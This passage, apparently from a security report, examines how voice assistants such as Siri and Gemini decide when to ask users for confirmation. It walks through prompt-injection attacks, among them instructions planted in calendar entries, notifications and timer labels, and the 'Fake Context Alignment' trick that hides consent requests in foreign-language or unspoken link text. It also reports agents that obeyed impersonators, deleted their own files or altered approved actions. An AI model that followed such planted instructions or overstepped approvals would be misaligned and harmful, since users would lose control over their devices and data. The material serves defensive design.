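Both kinds work best on material similar to their training data. Hong and colleagues trained a detector on cloned speech and measured an equal error rate of 0.83% on speech from the same cloning programs. The rate rose to 24.84% on speech from eight newer systems, while random guessing would give 50%. The second test used only 326 clips, but the difference is large. Background noise also raised the error rate to 16.24%, and adding noise to the training data reduced it to 2.55%.

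Playing a cloned voice through a loudspeaker makes it harder to detect as a fake, because the loudspeaker and the room can mask traces left by the cloning software. *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025) tested six open detectors on recordings before and after replay, and the best one's equal error rate rose from 10.6% to 24.8%. Training detectors on replayed speech helps. In *EchoFake* (2025), removing such recordings from the training data raised average error rates across six test sets by 1.5 to 6.2 percentage points.

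*ReplayFactor* (He, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026) describes a detector that judges separately whether speech is synthetic and whether it was played through a loudspeaker. On EchoFake's hardest test, the detector had an equal error rate of 3.05%, compared with 11.86% for the earlier baseline. Even at the lower rate, a smart speaker would wrongly refuse about four requests a week from an owner who makes 20 a day.

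The detector did much worse on another collection of recordings, with an F1 score of about 40%. F1 combines how many replayed fakes a detector finds with how often its findings are correct. On a third collection, in Chinese, it correctly classified 97% of replayed fakes from unfamiliar speech software, 83% from unfamiliar devices and 74% when both were unfamiliar. A real attacker chooses both the software and the loudspeaker, so the 74% figure seems the most relevant.

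Smart speakers have several microphones, which provide extra information about where a sound comes from. *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity* (2022) proposed a liveness check that uses them. But unfamiliar rooms remain one of the hardest problems for replay detection, according to *Acoustic Simulation Framework for Multi-channel Replay Speech Detection* (2025), and collecting enough varied recordings takes a lot of work.

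People aren't a dependable backup for detecting cloned voices. In Wang and colleagues' listening test, 30 volunteers judged 68% of the voice clones from the company ElevenLabs to be genuine, even though the researchers had told them to expect fakes.

### What Siri may do on a locked phone

A phone can ask for a passcode, fingerprint or face, which is a better check than the owner's voice. The hard part is deciding which requests should require it.

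Apple gives each App Intent an authentication policy, which determines whether the action can run while the device is locked. When a developer adopts a schema, or template, for an app's action, the action gets the schema's default policy, which is based on how sensitive the action and its data are.

The developer can make the policy stricter but not weaker. If the schema for deleting photos requires an unlocked device, a developer who tries to let the action run on a locked phone gets an error when building the app, which shows the weakest policy Apple allows. But a developer could require the user to unlock the phone for an action that Apple permits on the lock screen.

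Ordinary code enforces the policy deterministically, so a persuasive request or a mistake by Siri's model shouldn't change the outcome. Siri's confirmations are a separate defence and depend partly on the risk in the current situation.

The protection is weaker for custom actions that don't use a schema, because the developer has to choose a suitable policy. Apple asks developers to review how their actions behave on a locked phone.

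### Ways past the lock screen

A lock-screen policy also depends on the phone applying it correctly every time. Cluley (2026), in *Google's Gemini lets strangers send messages from your locked Android phone*, describes a flaw in Android 16 that affected phones with Gemini enabled on the lock screen. When someone asked Gemini to send a text, the phone correctly requested the PIN, but pressing two of Gemini's on-screen buttons at the same time sent the message without it.

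The flaw worked even if the owner had revoked Gemini's access to the messaging app. The attacker could then restore Gemini's access to other apps, including WhatsApp, by naming them in a request. These changes remained in the settings after the owner unlocked the phone. An attacker needed to hold the phone, but Gizchina's *Android Lockscreen Bug Lets Gemini Send Texts Without Your PIN* (2026) estimated that the trick took about three seconds and required no technical skill.

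Google said the flaw wasn't limited to its Pixel phones and a fix would arrive within the week. On 23 July, Privacy Guides' *Gemini is Allowing Attackers to Bypass the Android Lock Screen* (2026) still described the fix as on its way. Until it arrived, owners could protect themselves by stopping Gemini from working while the phone was locked, or at least from making calls and sending messages.

Privacy Guides also describes a flaw involving Gemini's Deep Research feature that gave an attacker more control, including over Google accounts and security settings. Google said it had patched the flaw in 2024, but the researcher who found it said the patch was incomplete and the flaw could still be exploited in 2026.

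Several earlier flaws were race conditions, in which software handles two nearly simultaneous events in an order its developers didn't expect. Payatu's *Android Lock Screen Bypass Through Google Gemini* describes one on Android 13 to 15 that involved opening an assistant while using a keyboard control. The researcher ndevtk (2025) found that apps opened from the lock screen could appear there briefly, exposing their contents. One way to open them was through Gemini, which skipped its PIN prompt when someone controlled it with a USB keyboard.

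Apple has had similar problems. At the security conference DEF CON 33 in August 2025, Richard Hyunho Im showed how to get sensitive data from locked, fully updated iPhones without special tools. The abstract, DEF CON's *Siri-ously Leaky* (2025), attributes the leaks to errors such as failing to check whether the phone was locked. One flaw was in Siri and another in Spotlight search. In February 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *State issues in macOS* (2026) listed another Siri flaw, on Macs, and rated its risk as low.

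All the flaws in the table required physical access to the device.

| Flaw | What an attacker could reach | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini on Android 16, pressing two buttons | Text and WhatsApp messages, and access to apps the owner had disconnected from Gemini | Google promised a fix in July 2026 |
| Gemini's Deep Research feature | Google account switching, security settings, Gemini conversation history, and lasting permission to call and send messages from the lock screen | Unfixed in 2026, according to the researcher |
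| Siri, CVE-2025-24198 | Sensitive data on a locked device | Apple lists it in its March 2025 updates, including iOS 18.4 |
| Spotlight, CVE-2024-44235 | Sensitive data on a locked device | Apple lists it in iOS 18.1, from October 2024 |
| Siri on Macs, CVE-2026-20662 | Sensitive user information | Update available |

The Siri flaws exposed information, while the Gemini flaws also let an attacker act as the owner. An assistant that can do more on the lock screen gives an attacker more to gain from a flaw, though the difference may also reflect what researchers looked for. In March 2025, Google let Gemini use more apps from the lock screen but still excluded personal information such as the calendar, according to TechRadar's *Google Gemini update makes the AI much more useful*.

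### When the owner makes the request

Even perfect identity checks would not stop most attacks that use invitations, emails and documents. In the calendar attack on Gemini, the owner makes the request on an unlocked phone, but the attacker wrote the instructions in the calendar entry that make Gemini open the window. Speaker recognition can't catch this because it identifies only the person speaking.

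In Apple's example of an injection, a user asks an app to organise a tea party, and an event in their calendar contains instructions to delete data. Requiring an unlocked phone for deletion doesn't help, because the user has already unlocked it.

A lock-screen policy can still limit what an injection does if it arrives while the phone is locked. For example, when the owner asks to hear their notifications through earphones, a malicious message might try to make the assistant delete photos. If deletion requires authentication, the owner has to unlock the phone first. But this protection fails if the owner unlocks the phone without knowing why.

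## Deciding which actions need the user's confirmation

Identity checks can establish that the owner made a request, but not that the owner wants the action the assistant is about to take. A confirmation checks this directly, because the assistant describes the action, such as deleting 12 photos, and waits for the user to agree. If an injection caused the action, this may be the user's only chance to notice before the photos are gone.

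A confirmation is much narrower than a permission. A user who gives Gemini permission to send texts has allowed every text until they change the setting, while a confirmation covers only one text with a specific recipient and wording.

### Where the question has to come

An assistant should ask for confirmation after the model has produced a complete tool call, but before any code carries it out. If a user says, "Answer the latest email from the plumber," the assistant should ask once the recipient and text of the reply are filled in. If it asked straight away, the user would have little to judge, because the model wouldn't yet have read the email or chosen what to do about it. A yes would also cover anything the text of the email later caused the model to do.

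A designer can't rely on the model to ask for confirmation. In the AudioHijack experiments, Voxtral-Mini asked inconsistently. Text that can make a model send an email can also make it skip the question, so ordinary code has to intercept the tool call and hold it until the user answers.

*Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes a checkpoint of this kind, called a policy engine. It receives every action the model requests and can allow it, block it or ask the user to confirm it, depending on factors such as whether the action is reversible, whether it involves money and whether the agent has recently processed untrusted data. In one example, the engine blocks any purchase over $500 and asks the user about purchases between $100 and $500. Because the engine runs outside the model, an injection that changes what the model tries to buy can't change those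 limits.

Google uses a central policy engine for Gemini in Workspace, its set of email and office apps. Gavish counts user confirmation among Google's deterministic defences, and notes that Google can adjust these by changing a configuration, which is faster than retraining a model. Confirmation is only partly deterministic, though, because code can guarantee that the question appears but the result depends on the user's answer.

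### How Siri decides when to ask

Apple described its system for Siri to developers in June 2026. It works as follows:

1. A developer builds an action to fit one of Apple's schemas, such as the one for deleting photos. The action automatically receives the schema's risk information, which describes its side effects.
2. A user makes a request, and Siri's model chooses the action and fills in the details.
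3. Before the action runs, a component called Risk Evaluation combines the risk information with the current state of the system.
4. If the overall risk is high, Siri asks the user to confirm.
5. If the user agrees, the action runs. If the user declines, the system never calls the action.

Apple's three examples of risky side effects are deleting something from the device, sending data out, and changing content that the user shares with other people. Siri is more likely to ask for confirmation before such actions, but it isn't guaranteed to. In the developer forum thread *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, an Apple engineer writes only that Siri "may automatically confirm" actions like deletions.

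Because Apple writes the risk information for each schema, a developer can't mark a deletion as harmless. Systems that let suppliers describe their own tools lack this protection. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project lists four labels a supplier can attach to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating it is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. A missing label counts as the riskier answer. But a supplier can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files, so the project tells assistants not to trust labels from untrusted suppliers.

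Even honest labels aren't enough to determine which actions need confirmation, because a tool's risk depends on what else happens in the conversation, as Willison's three conditions imply. This is presumably why Apple's system takes the current state into account. Apple doesn't explain what that state includes, but its engineers say sending data out is more dangerous in a "poisoned context", which suggests that the system considers whether untrusted content has entered the conversation.

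### A timer that carries instructions

Apple's example of the kitchen timer also shows why a fixed risk label isn't enough. The attack could go like this:

1. A user asks Siri about an email from a stranger. Hidden instructions make the model set a timer and copy the attacker's text into its label, an optional field that would normally contain a word like "pasta".
2. The user starts a new conversation. The email is no longer part of what the model reads, but the timer is still running.
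3. The user asks which timers are running. Siri fetches the list, and the attacker's text enters the new conversation along with the label.

The second conversation may even look safer than the first, because the user hasn't opened any email in it.

People would find it maddening if Siri asked them to confirm every timer, but if it never asked, attackers could use the timer's label freely. Apple's solution is for Siri to decide based on what has happened so far in the conversation. "Set a timer for ten minutes" would probably run immediately in a new conversation, but Siri might ask for confirmation of the same action after reading an email from a stranger.

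The question would also have to include the label. A user who hears "Set a ten-minute timer?" has no reason to suspect anything.

The same problem can arise with any action that saves text the assistant may read later, such as adding a reminder, a note or a calendar event. Creating a calendar event can also leak data immediately, as in Miggo's attack on Gemini, even though it seems about as harmless as setting a timer.

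### Checks that developers can add

Apple also provides tools for developers who build their own agent into an app. Its example is a social network for tea drinkers, with an agent that can order tea. The developer adds a check that the framework runs before every tool call. In outline:

```
before each tool call:
    if the tool is not "order tea", let it run
    otherwise, ask the user
    if the user does not agree, throw an error
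```

The framework automatically runs the check between the model's output and the code that carries out the call, so the model can't avoid it. If the check throws an error, the tool doesn't run and control returns to the agent's loop.

Apple recommends this design because one check covers all the tools. However, the example lets every tool except the one it names run without asking the user. If the developer later added a tool for ordering teapots, the agent could spend money without confirmation until someone updated the check. A safer version would ask about every tool except those the developer has judged harmless.

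Apps can also ask for confirmation in the actions they offer to Siri. Apple's *requestConfirmation()* function, available since iOS 16, displays a prompt and throws an error if the person cancels. According to the Apple engineer in the forum thread, developers whose actions don't use a schema have to request confirmation this way. The protection then depends on the developer remembering to call the function before the code that deletes the data.

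### What Gemini and Alexa+ ask about

A screen can add useful detail to a confirmation request. In an example from Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), a user tells Gemini to delete all of Saturday's events. Gemini finds three, displays their details and asks the user to confirm. If one were an important meeting the user had forgotten, they could spot it in the list.

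When Gemini operates an app's screen, Google distinguishes between actions the user confirms and actions the user performs. Gemini aims to ask before it messages a driver or changes a delivery address. For passwords, payment details, final payments and new accounts, it may pause and have the user take control. Handing over control is the stronger protection because the user sees the app's own payment page and has to press the button, but it means that step can't be done hands-free.

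Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* gives a longer list for the web browser. Gemini aims to ask before submitting forms, scheduling events, modifying the user's data, or opening sites with highly sensitive financial or health data. The last of these is unusual, since most confirmations concern what an assistant changes or sends. Asking before the assistant reads private data can keep that data out of a conversation that an attacker may already control.

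Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* says that Gemini is designed to require confirmation before purchases, but the help page for screen operation warns that Gemini might still buy something without permission. A user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may also be unable to stop a mistake, according to Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps*. Google's overview of Android's AppFunctions doesn't describe any risk information like that in Apple's schemas.

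According to Amazon's checkout guide for developers of Alexa+ add-ons, dated August 2026, Alexa+ itself handles the voice code, the choice of card and the final confirmation of a purchase. Developers must not build their own card forms or code prompts. If a customer taps "Book now" in an add-on, the add-on sends Alexa+ a message, and Alexa+ starts the same checkout as it would for a spoken request. This consistency could help customers recognise a fake, since an add-on that asks for their code is breaking the rules. However, the guide covers only purchases, and an assistant that can also send emails and control a home needs rules for those actions too.

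### Countdowns, notices and undo

Besides confirmation questions, Nassi and colleagues recommend involving the user through a countdown with a cancel button, a notice after each action, and a way to reverse it. If an assistant opened the windows, for example, the notice could include a button to close them.

These measures differ most in what happens when the user doesn't respond.

| Measure | If the user doesn't respond | By voice alone | With a screen |
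|---|---|---|---|
| Question before the action | Nothing happens | Works if a short sentence can describe the action | Can display the full address, amount or list |
| Countdown | The action goes ahead | The user must hear it and object in time | Works while the user is looking |
| Notice afterwards | The action stands | Easy to miss, and others may overhear it | Can stay visible until the user checks it |
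| Undo | The action stands | Works if the user knows what happened | A button can accompany the notice |

Nassi and colleagues left the countdown out of their risk estimates because it relies on the user to prevent the attack. They recommend it as a last resort. It seems particularly weak for a smart speaker, because the action goes ahead if the user has left the room and doesn't cancel it. A confirmation question would block the action until the user answered.

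Notices are already common. A customer who books something through Alexa+ gets a confirmation email from the service provider, according to Amazon's *How Third-Party Services Work with Alexa+*. On Android, a notification stays visible while Gemini operates an app in the background, and the user can't dismiss it. Google also plans a history showing which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used. That would help someone who already suspects a problem, but someone who first checks two days later would find no record of it.

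Undo works well for actions that can be fully reversed, such as switching on a light or moving a meeting. It is nearly useless when private data leaks, because an attacker who has read an email still knows what it said. Opening a window is only partly reversible, since the user can close it again but a burglar may already have entered.

In another proposal from Nassi and colleagues, the assistant would work out its response twice, once with the outside data and once without, and ask the user to confirm if the results differed. In the window attack, only the version with the malicious invitation would open the window, so the assistant would ask. But many honest requests depend on outside data. If a user asks the assistant to add the ingredients in Lisa's email to a shopping list, the results will always differ, and the user will have to confirm each such request.

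Confirmation questions must be short when users hear them or read them from a distance. Amazon's *Alexa+ MCP Design Guide* tells developers that every add-on must work by voice alone, and that customers read Echo screens from across the room, often while doing something else. It recommends a title, one or two further details and text that people can scan in under a second. Applied to confirmations, this advice means choosing the one or two details most likely to reveal an attack, such as who will receive a message, and leaving out the rest.

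### How often people refuse

Every confirmation request takes time and attention, and people who see many harmless ones learn to agree without reading. Phone makers faced this problem long before language models. Android, for example, used to list an app's permissions when the user installed it. In a 2012 study by Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to that list, and only 3% of the 308 online survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

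The best recent figures on how often users approve confirmation requests come from Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs software on a user's computer. It has traditionally asked before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says this causes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported that users approved 93% of requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* later put the figure at 97%.

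Most of the commands were probably safe, as Anthropic points out, and an attentive user would approve those too, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. A test with dangerous commands gives better evidence. According to the website Hyrax, Anthropic's testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%), while a classifier, a model that judges each command automatically, blocked 937 (89%).

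The testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Fatigue clearly matters, but it can't be the only cause, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Showing fewer prompts might bring the rate back to 17%, but raising it much further would require prompts that are easier to judge.

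These numbers may not apply directly to a phone. Even a programmer can find a software command hard to understand, whereas most people can judge "Send £400 to this account?" Anthropic also used the results to justify having the classifier replace most manual approvals, so it had an interest in the comparison. A complete comparison would also include how many harmless commands each side blocked. But a driver asked to confirm an action in traffic is unlikely to consider it more carefully than a software tester at a desk.

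People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. gu-log's *Anthropic Analyzed Millions of Claude Code Sessions* (2026), a summary of another Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent work without asking for approval about 20% of the time, and experienced users more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to watch for trouble instead of approving each step. This requires seeing the agent's progress, which someone talking to a speaker in another room can't do.

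### Fewer questions, chosen by whom?

These findings favour asking users rarely, at points where their answer can make a difference. Claude Code users rejected only 3% of individual requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully but click through individual requests. This is plausible, although users may have rejected many plans because they wanted the work done differently, not because of security concerns.

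Gemini can also show the user a plan before it operates an app. But the user approves the plan before Gemini has read the menus, reviews and messages inside the app, so the plan can't include steps that an injection adds later. It would be better for the assistant to ask for approval of the plan once, and again only if it departs from the plan or reaches a step that the user can't reverse.

Fixed rules about which steps need confirmation are predictable but crude. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an assistant sending an email after reading a document. The user may have asked it to send a summary to a colleague, or an attacker may be using it to steal the document. Asking for confirmation every time would annoy the user who requested the email, but never asking would let the theft go through. A system like Apple's can consider the circumstances and ask only when the action looks suspicious.

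The drawback is that nobody outside Apple can predict when Siri will ask for confirmation. If Siri doesn't ask, a user can't tell whether the action was safe or the system misjudged it. Developers have a similar problem. In the forum thread *Confirmation, permissions, and reversibility for agentic actions*, one asked whether developers could specify an action's level of risk and whether apps could get a record of what Siri had done. An Apple engineer referred the developer to another forum.

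Keeping the exact rules secret offers some protection, but probably not much. It makes it harder for an attacker to design an action that falls just below the threshold for confirmation, but the attacker can still buy an iPhone and try different versions of an injection until one runs without a confirmation prompt.

The system's risk rating also fits poorly with Apple's own advice to developers, which is to start with deterministic defences because their guarantees are easier to audit. Once the system has rated an action as high-risk, the rest is deterministic, but outsiders can't audit the rating. Developers can partly make up for this by configuring their own confirmations in addition to those the system triggers, as Apple explains in *Guardrails for Siri + App Intents*. This helps only if the developer has thought about the risk.

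Apple could keep its contextual system and still publish a short list of actions that always require confirmation, such as payments, permanent deletions and messages to people the user has never contacted. The system could also require confirmation for other actions in suspicious circumstances, but it could never skip confirmation for an action on the list. Users would then know that something had gone wrong if a payment went through without their confirmation.

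## How a user's confirmation can be faked or misdirected

Suppose Siri asks, "Send this photo to Dana?" and receives a yes. Siri should send the photo only if the yes came from the user, the user heard that exact question, and the action that runs is sending that photo to Dana. Researchers have found ways to break each of these conditions in real products, sometimes without the user making any mistake.

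European rules for online payments address a similar problem. The code a customer enters to approve a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must make the code invalid. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) adapts this idea to AI agents. Under its test, an approval protects the user only if an attacker who controls the agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action that runs. A question in the agent's own chat fails the test, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can post in the chat can answer it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) likewise doesn't count a "confirmed" flag that the model sets itself as confirmation.

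### When the answer doesn't come from the user

In Esposito and colleagues' attack on the Echo, the attacker's recording supplied the spoken "yes". In the refund attack on phone agents, the agent itself tapped "Allow". Guilherme Rambo, a developer and security researcher, found a more direct method while Apple was testing macOS 27, the 2026 version of its Mac operating system. Ben (2026) describes the attack in *„Hey Siri, wer hat Ja gesagt?“*, an article for the German Apple news site ifun.

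Siri AI can send a photo through a messaging app that has no access to the user's photo library. It asks the user to confirm before sharing personal information. But a faulty permission check let an app submit both a request and the answer to Siri's question, and Siri treated both as coming from the user. In Rambo's demonstrations, a malicious app obtained private photos and the user's location, and the same method could unlock a door lock connected to Apple Home.

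In this attack, Siri asked the right question and ran the action it had described. The app answered the question itself, so the attack didn't have to trick the model with hidden instructions or mislead the user. Asking more often would presumably not have helped, since the app could have answered those questions too.

Rambo told Apple about the flaw on 31 July 2026, and Apple fixed the check before the public release. Apple's security notes for macOS 27 list the flaw as CVE-2026-43736. An attacker would first have had to get a malicious app onto the Mac. Rambo's findings, which he published in December, don't show whether the attack would also have worked on an iPhone.

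According to the vulnerability database GCVE (2026), some versions of OpenClaw, an open-source agent, treated an empty list of approvers as authorisation, when it should have meant that nobody could approve the action. So an attacker who knew the ID of a waiting request could approve it. The developers fixed this in version 2026.4.12.

Agents that check identity through a chat make the same kind of error without any bug in the code. Kodathala and colleagues cite several cases from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week security test of agents. In one, someone changed their Discord display name to the owner's and opened a private channel. The agent mistook them for the owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access. In another, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested it, who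 wasn't the owner. Two other agents correctly distrusted an email but tried to verify it by asking the account that might have been compromised.

### When the user hears a different question

SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (June 2026) describes an attack in which the user says yes to one question and the system records it as the answer to another. The researcher, Or Yair, aimed to bypass the protections Google had added after the invitation study.

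This time he put his instructions in messages. On Android, Gemini's Utilities agent can read the phone's notifications, and Gemini treated text inside them as instructions. An attacker only had to make a notification appear, through WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram, an ordinary text message or any other app that can show one. The phone didn't need a malicious app, as The Hacker News points out. The attack worked only on Android because Gemini can't read notifications on iPhones or on the web.

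Yair argues that voice assistants are especially vulnerable to attacks that need the user to respond. When Gemini asks a question, it switches on the microphone and waits for a reply, so an injection can start an exchange by making it ask one. People are also most likely to have Gemini read their notifications aloud when they can't look at the screen.

The simplest version of the attack only changed what Gemini said. Yair made it announce a fake WhatsApp message in which a named manager asked the user to upload research documents to a particular Google Drive folder. The attacker didn't need to know a name, because the injected text could include an instruction to use the first real sender Gemini found in the user's notifications. That would let an attacker send the same text to many people.

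Getting Gemini to operate devices was harder. Google had blocked delayed tool invocation, in which a planted instruction waits for the user's next reply. Yair's injection contained an instruction to open a window after the user said "yes" or "thanks", but Gemini never opened it. Gemini did open the window when the injection first made it ask, "Do you want to open the window?" and the user said yes.

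Yair inferred that Google's check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output and allowed a powerful action only if the reply made sense as consent. He tested from the outside, so the real check may have worked differently.

If it did work that way, it was a reasonable idea with a gap in it. The check examined the text Gemini had produced, while the user knew only what they had heard and understood. Yair calls his method of exploiting this gap Fake Context Alignment, and he found two versions:

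- Gemini asks for permission in a language the user doesn't speak, then asks something harmless in the user's own language. The user takes the foreign sentence for a glitch and answers the second question.
- Gemini puts the request for permission in the text of a link, which its speech software doesn't read aloud. Meanwhile, it asks aloud whether the user is still there.

He then combined them by placing a foreign-language request inside a silent link. The user heard a normal exchange in English, and anyone who glanced at the screen would have seen a link they couldn't read.

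### What the Gemini attack achieved

With this false consent, Yair could repeat most of the attacks from the invitation study. He could operate windows, lights and a boiler through Google Home, open web pages that downloaded files or revealed the phone's approximate location, and make the phone join a Zoom call and stream video.

He could also make lasting changes, which the SafeBreach team hadn't managed in its earlier attempts with delayed tool invocation. In one demonstration, Gemini silently asked whether it should remember the user's name as "Danny", and saved the name when the user said yes to something else. In another, it scheduled a task to read the user's recent messages every day at 8 pm. Gemini's memory is tied to the user's account, so a false entry planted through a phone could also affect Gemini on a tablet, a computer or a smart speaker. The recurring task may be more dangerous,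 because each reading gives the attacker another chance to send the model new instructions.

SafeBreach published videos of the attacks, but no success rates for the working versions and no trial with people who didn't know what was happening. Some users might well ask what the foreign sentence meant. The silent link seems more likely to succeed with a driver, because it gives them no reason to be suspicious. The Hacker News reported no evidence that anyone had used the technique against real victims.

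### Whether Google's fix was enough

Yair reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier, a model that looks for malicious text, had stopped the injections and the new way of triggering delayed actions. SafeBreach published the details in June 2026. SecurityWeek's *Gemini Voice Assistant Hijacked via Messaging Notifications* reports that it did so to raise awareness of a persistent risk and encourage stronger defences.

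The fix runs on Google's servers, so users don't need to install anything. Those who don't want to depend on it can disconnect Utilities in Gemini's settings or take away the Google app's permission to read notifications.

Yair blames Gemini's design. He argues that as long as one model receives both the system's instructions and the conversation with the user, an attacker only has to seem legitimate enough. A better classifier doesn't answer this argument, because it is a probabilistic defence that tries to recognise attacks. Google didn't report any change to what counts as the user's consent. The record so far also supports Yair. He had found a way around Google's previous fix, and two months after Google confirmed the new one, Miggo disclosed another injection attack on Gemini that used ordinary language.

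But his diagnosis goes further than this attack requires. Fake Context Alignment depended on the model following instructions in a message, which nobody knows how to prevent reliably. It also depended on Google's software accepting a sentence written by the model as proof that the user had heard a question. Google could fix the second problem with ordinary code. If the phone had composed the question about the window and read it aloud, a yes to some other question wouldn't have counted, even if the attacker fully controlled the model.

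That change wouldn't have stopped the false message from the manager. In that case, the user uploads the documents and Gemini takes no action, so there is nothing to confirm.

### When a different action runs

A user can answer a genuine question honestly and still get the wrong result. This happens when the question leaves out part of the action, or when the action changes after the user agrees.

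*Right Tool, Wrong Parameters* (2026) points out that an attacker can keep the user's intended action and change only its parameters, as in the data poisoning that Apple describes. In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The compromised agent adds a blind copy to the attacker's address and doesn't mention it when asking for approval. They showed the agent's approval request to 15 current language models acting as automated approvers. All 15 approved it when they saw the agent's own description, and one explained that "The action matches the user's request exactly". All of them refused once the description was built by ordinary code from the real tool call.

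Even a complete description of an action doesn't help if the action can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten agent runtimes, the software that connects a model to its tools and carries out its calls. In four of the eight they could test for this problem, other code or a stored history could alter an approved action.

Operating systems' own permission prompts have had similar flaws. wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?* describes a 2025 flaw that let any app make a Mac show a real permission prompt with another app's name on it. If the user agreed, the permission went to whichever app the attacker had chosen. For example, the attacker could wait until the user opened Voice Memos and then request microphone access in that app's name, which few people would find odd.

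This happened because macOS took the name on the prompt from one part of the app's message and the recipient of the permission from another, without checking that they matched. Apple fixed the flaw in macOS Sequoia 15.5 but told the researcher it wouldn't fix it in two older versions, Ventura and Sonoma. Even when the system itself displays the prompt, the displayed text and the resulting action must come from the same data.

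Yair's Zoom attack relied on a similar mismatch. Google had begun to check web addresses against Safe Browsing, its database of dangerous sites, and Gemini refused to open those it considered unsafe or didn't recognise. Yair used an address with a safe rating, which redirected the phone to a Zoom link. Gemini followed the redirect without asking. A user who had agreed to open that website wouldn't have agreed to a video call. (In the demonstration, Yair set up the redirect on a local server, so the test doesn't show how long a real site would keep its rating after it began redirecting visitors.)

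### Tying the yes to one exact action

To prevent all of these failures, the system has to write the question itself, using the tool call that is about to run. It has to tie the answer to that call's exact parameters and check where the answer came from. Kodathala and colleagues built a design of this kind, called Agent Step-Up, which works as follows:

1. The agent requests an action. A gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control, intercepts the request.
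2. The gateway rewrites the request in a standard form and stores it.
3. Ordinary code produces a card from the stored version and displays it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box, marked as untrusted.
4. If the user agrees, the phone signs a fingerprint of the stored request with a passkey, a secret key that the agent can't reach.
5. The gateway runs the stored request and nothing else.

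In simplified notation, let q be the agent's request, including the tool, its arguments and details such as the session. The gateway computes

Δ = Canon(q)  and  h = H(Δ)

Canon puts the request into the standard form, and H turns it into a short string, the fingerprint h. Finding a different request with the same fingerprint is practically impossible. A later action Δ′ may run under the approval only if H(Δ′) = h. If the agent changes a payment from £40 to £400 after the user agrees, the fingerprints no longer match. Each approval also expires and works only once, so the agent can't reuse it.

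The researchers compared this design with several simpler ways of asking.

| Way of asking | What the user sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Question in the agent's chat | The agent's wording | The agent controls the question, and others may answer |
| Card on the phone with the agent's text | The agent's description | It can leave out or misstate details |
| One-time code | A request for a code | The code can approve a different action |
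| Approval of a whole session | A request to let the agent continue | It covers actions the user hasn't seen |
| Payment-style approval | The payee and amount | Other details stay hidden |
| System card on the agent's own device | The full action | It fails if an attacker takes over the device |

### How such designs did in tests

Kodathala and colleagues tested a design that ties each approval to a particular action, using 27,108 scripted trials and attacks from AgentDojo, a standard test set for prompt injection. The design stopped every attempt to substitute a different action or reuse an old approval. These attacks succeeded every time when approvals weren't tied to a particular action.

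The researchers tested the card separately, using a simulated approver that compared the displayed text with the user's task. The attack succeeded 54% of the time when the agent wrote a false description and 3% of the time when trusted code wrote the card. In a broader test, the card raised the share of attacks that the 15 language models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, though the researchers attribute most of these refusals to placeholder text in their test material.

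In these experiments, the source of the text mattered more than the use of a second device. Asking on a separate phone had no measurable advantage over showing a trusted card on the machine that ran the agent. This is encouraging for phone assistants, because a phone's operating system can display such a card without extra equipment. But the system must prevent apps from interfering with the card or the user's answer, which the macOS 27 beta failed to do.

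The design also did little against repeated requests. When a compromised agent kept asking, the simulated approver eventually gave in 45% to 60% of the time. This resembles the prompt fatigue that Anthropic found in human testers. Limiting the number of requests would be an obvious protection, but none of the seven runtimes that the researchers could test for this had a limit.

*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar design for web browsers operated by an AI agent. The system reads the recipient, amount, file and destination from the form the agent is about to submit, instead of relying on the button's label, which could say anything the page's creator chose. It also checks whether these details came from the user's request or from the page. The browser then asks the user to confirm in its own interface, which the page can't cover or alter, and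 checks the action again just before running it.

Without this protection, attacks succeeded between 68% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. With it, none succeeded. The agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks. The system blocked no legitimate actions, so the failures presumably had other causes, such as errors by the agents. However, the test had only 24 scenarios, and a program approved or refused in place of a human.

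Neither team tested its design on real people. Their results show that an accurate description gives an attentive approver enough information to refuse, but not how often a tired or distracted person would refuse.

### Asking by voice

Neither team tested a voice assistant. A voice version could use fixed sentences that ordinary code fills in, such as "Open the living-room window?" The system would ask the question in the user's language and accept only a reply to it as consent. Yair's attack would then fail, because nothing Gemini said or silently displayed would count as a request for consent.

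An attacker could still make the assistant imitate the system's question, much as malicious voice skills have imitated Google Assistant. But the attacker would gain nothing, because the code would ignore a yes to any question it hadn't generated.

A more worrying attack would use the assistant's speech to prepare the user for the system's real confirmation question. The assistant might say that it is about to run a sound test and that the user should answer yes. A screen can show the model's words in a box marked as untrusted, but speech has no obvious equivalent. The system could silence the model as soon as an action needs confirmation, but the model might already have said enough to mislead the user.

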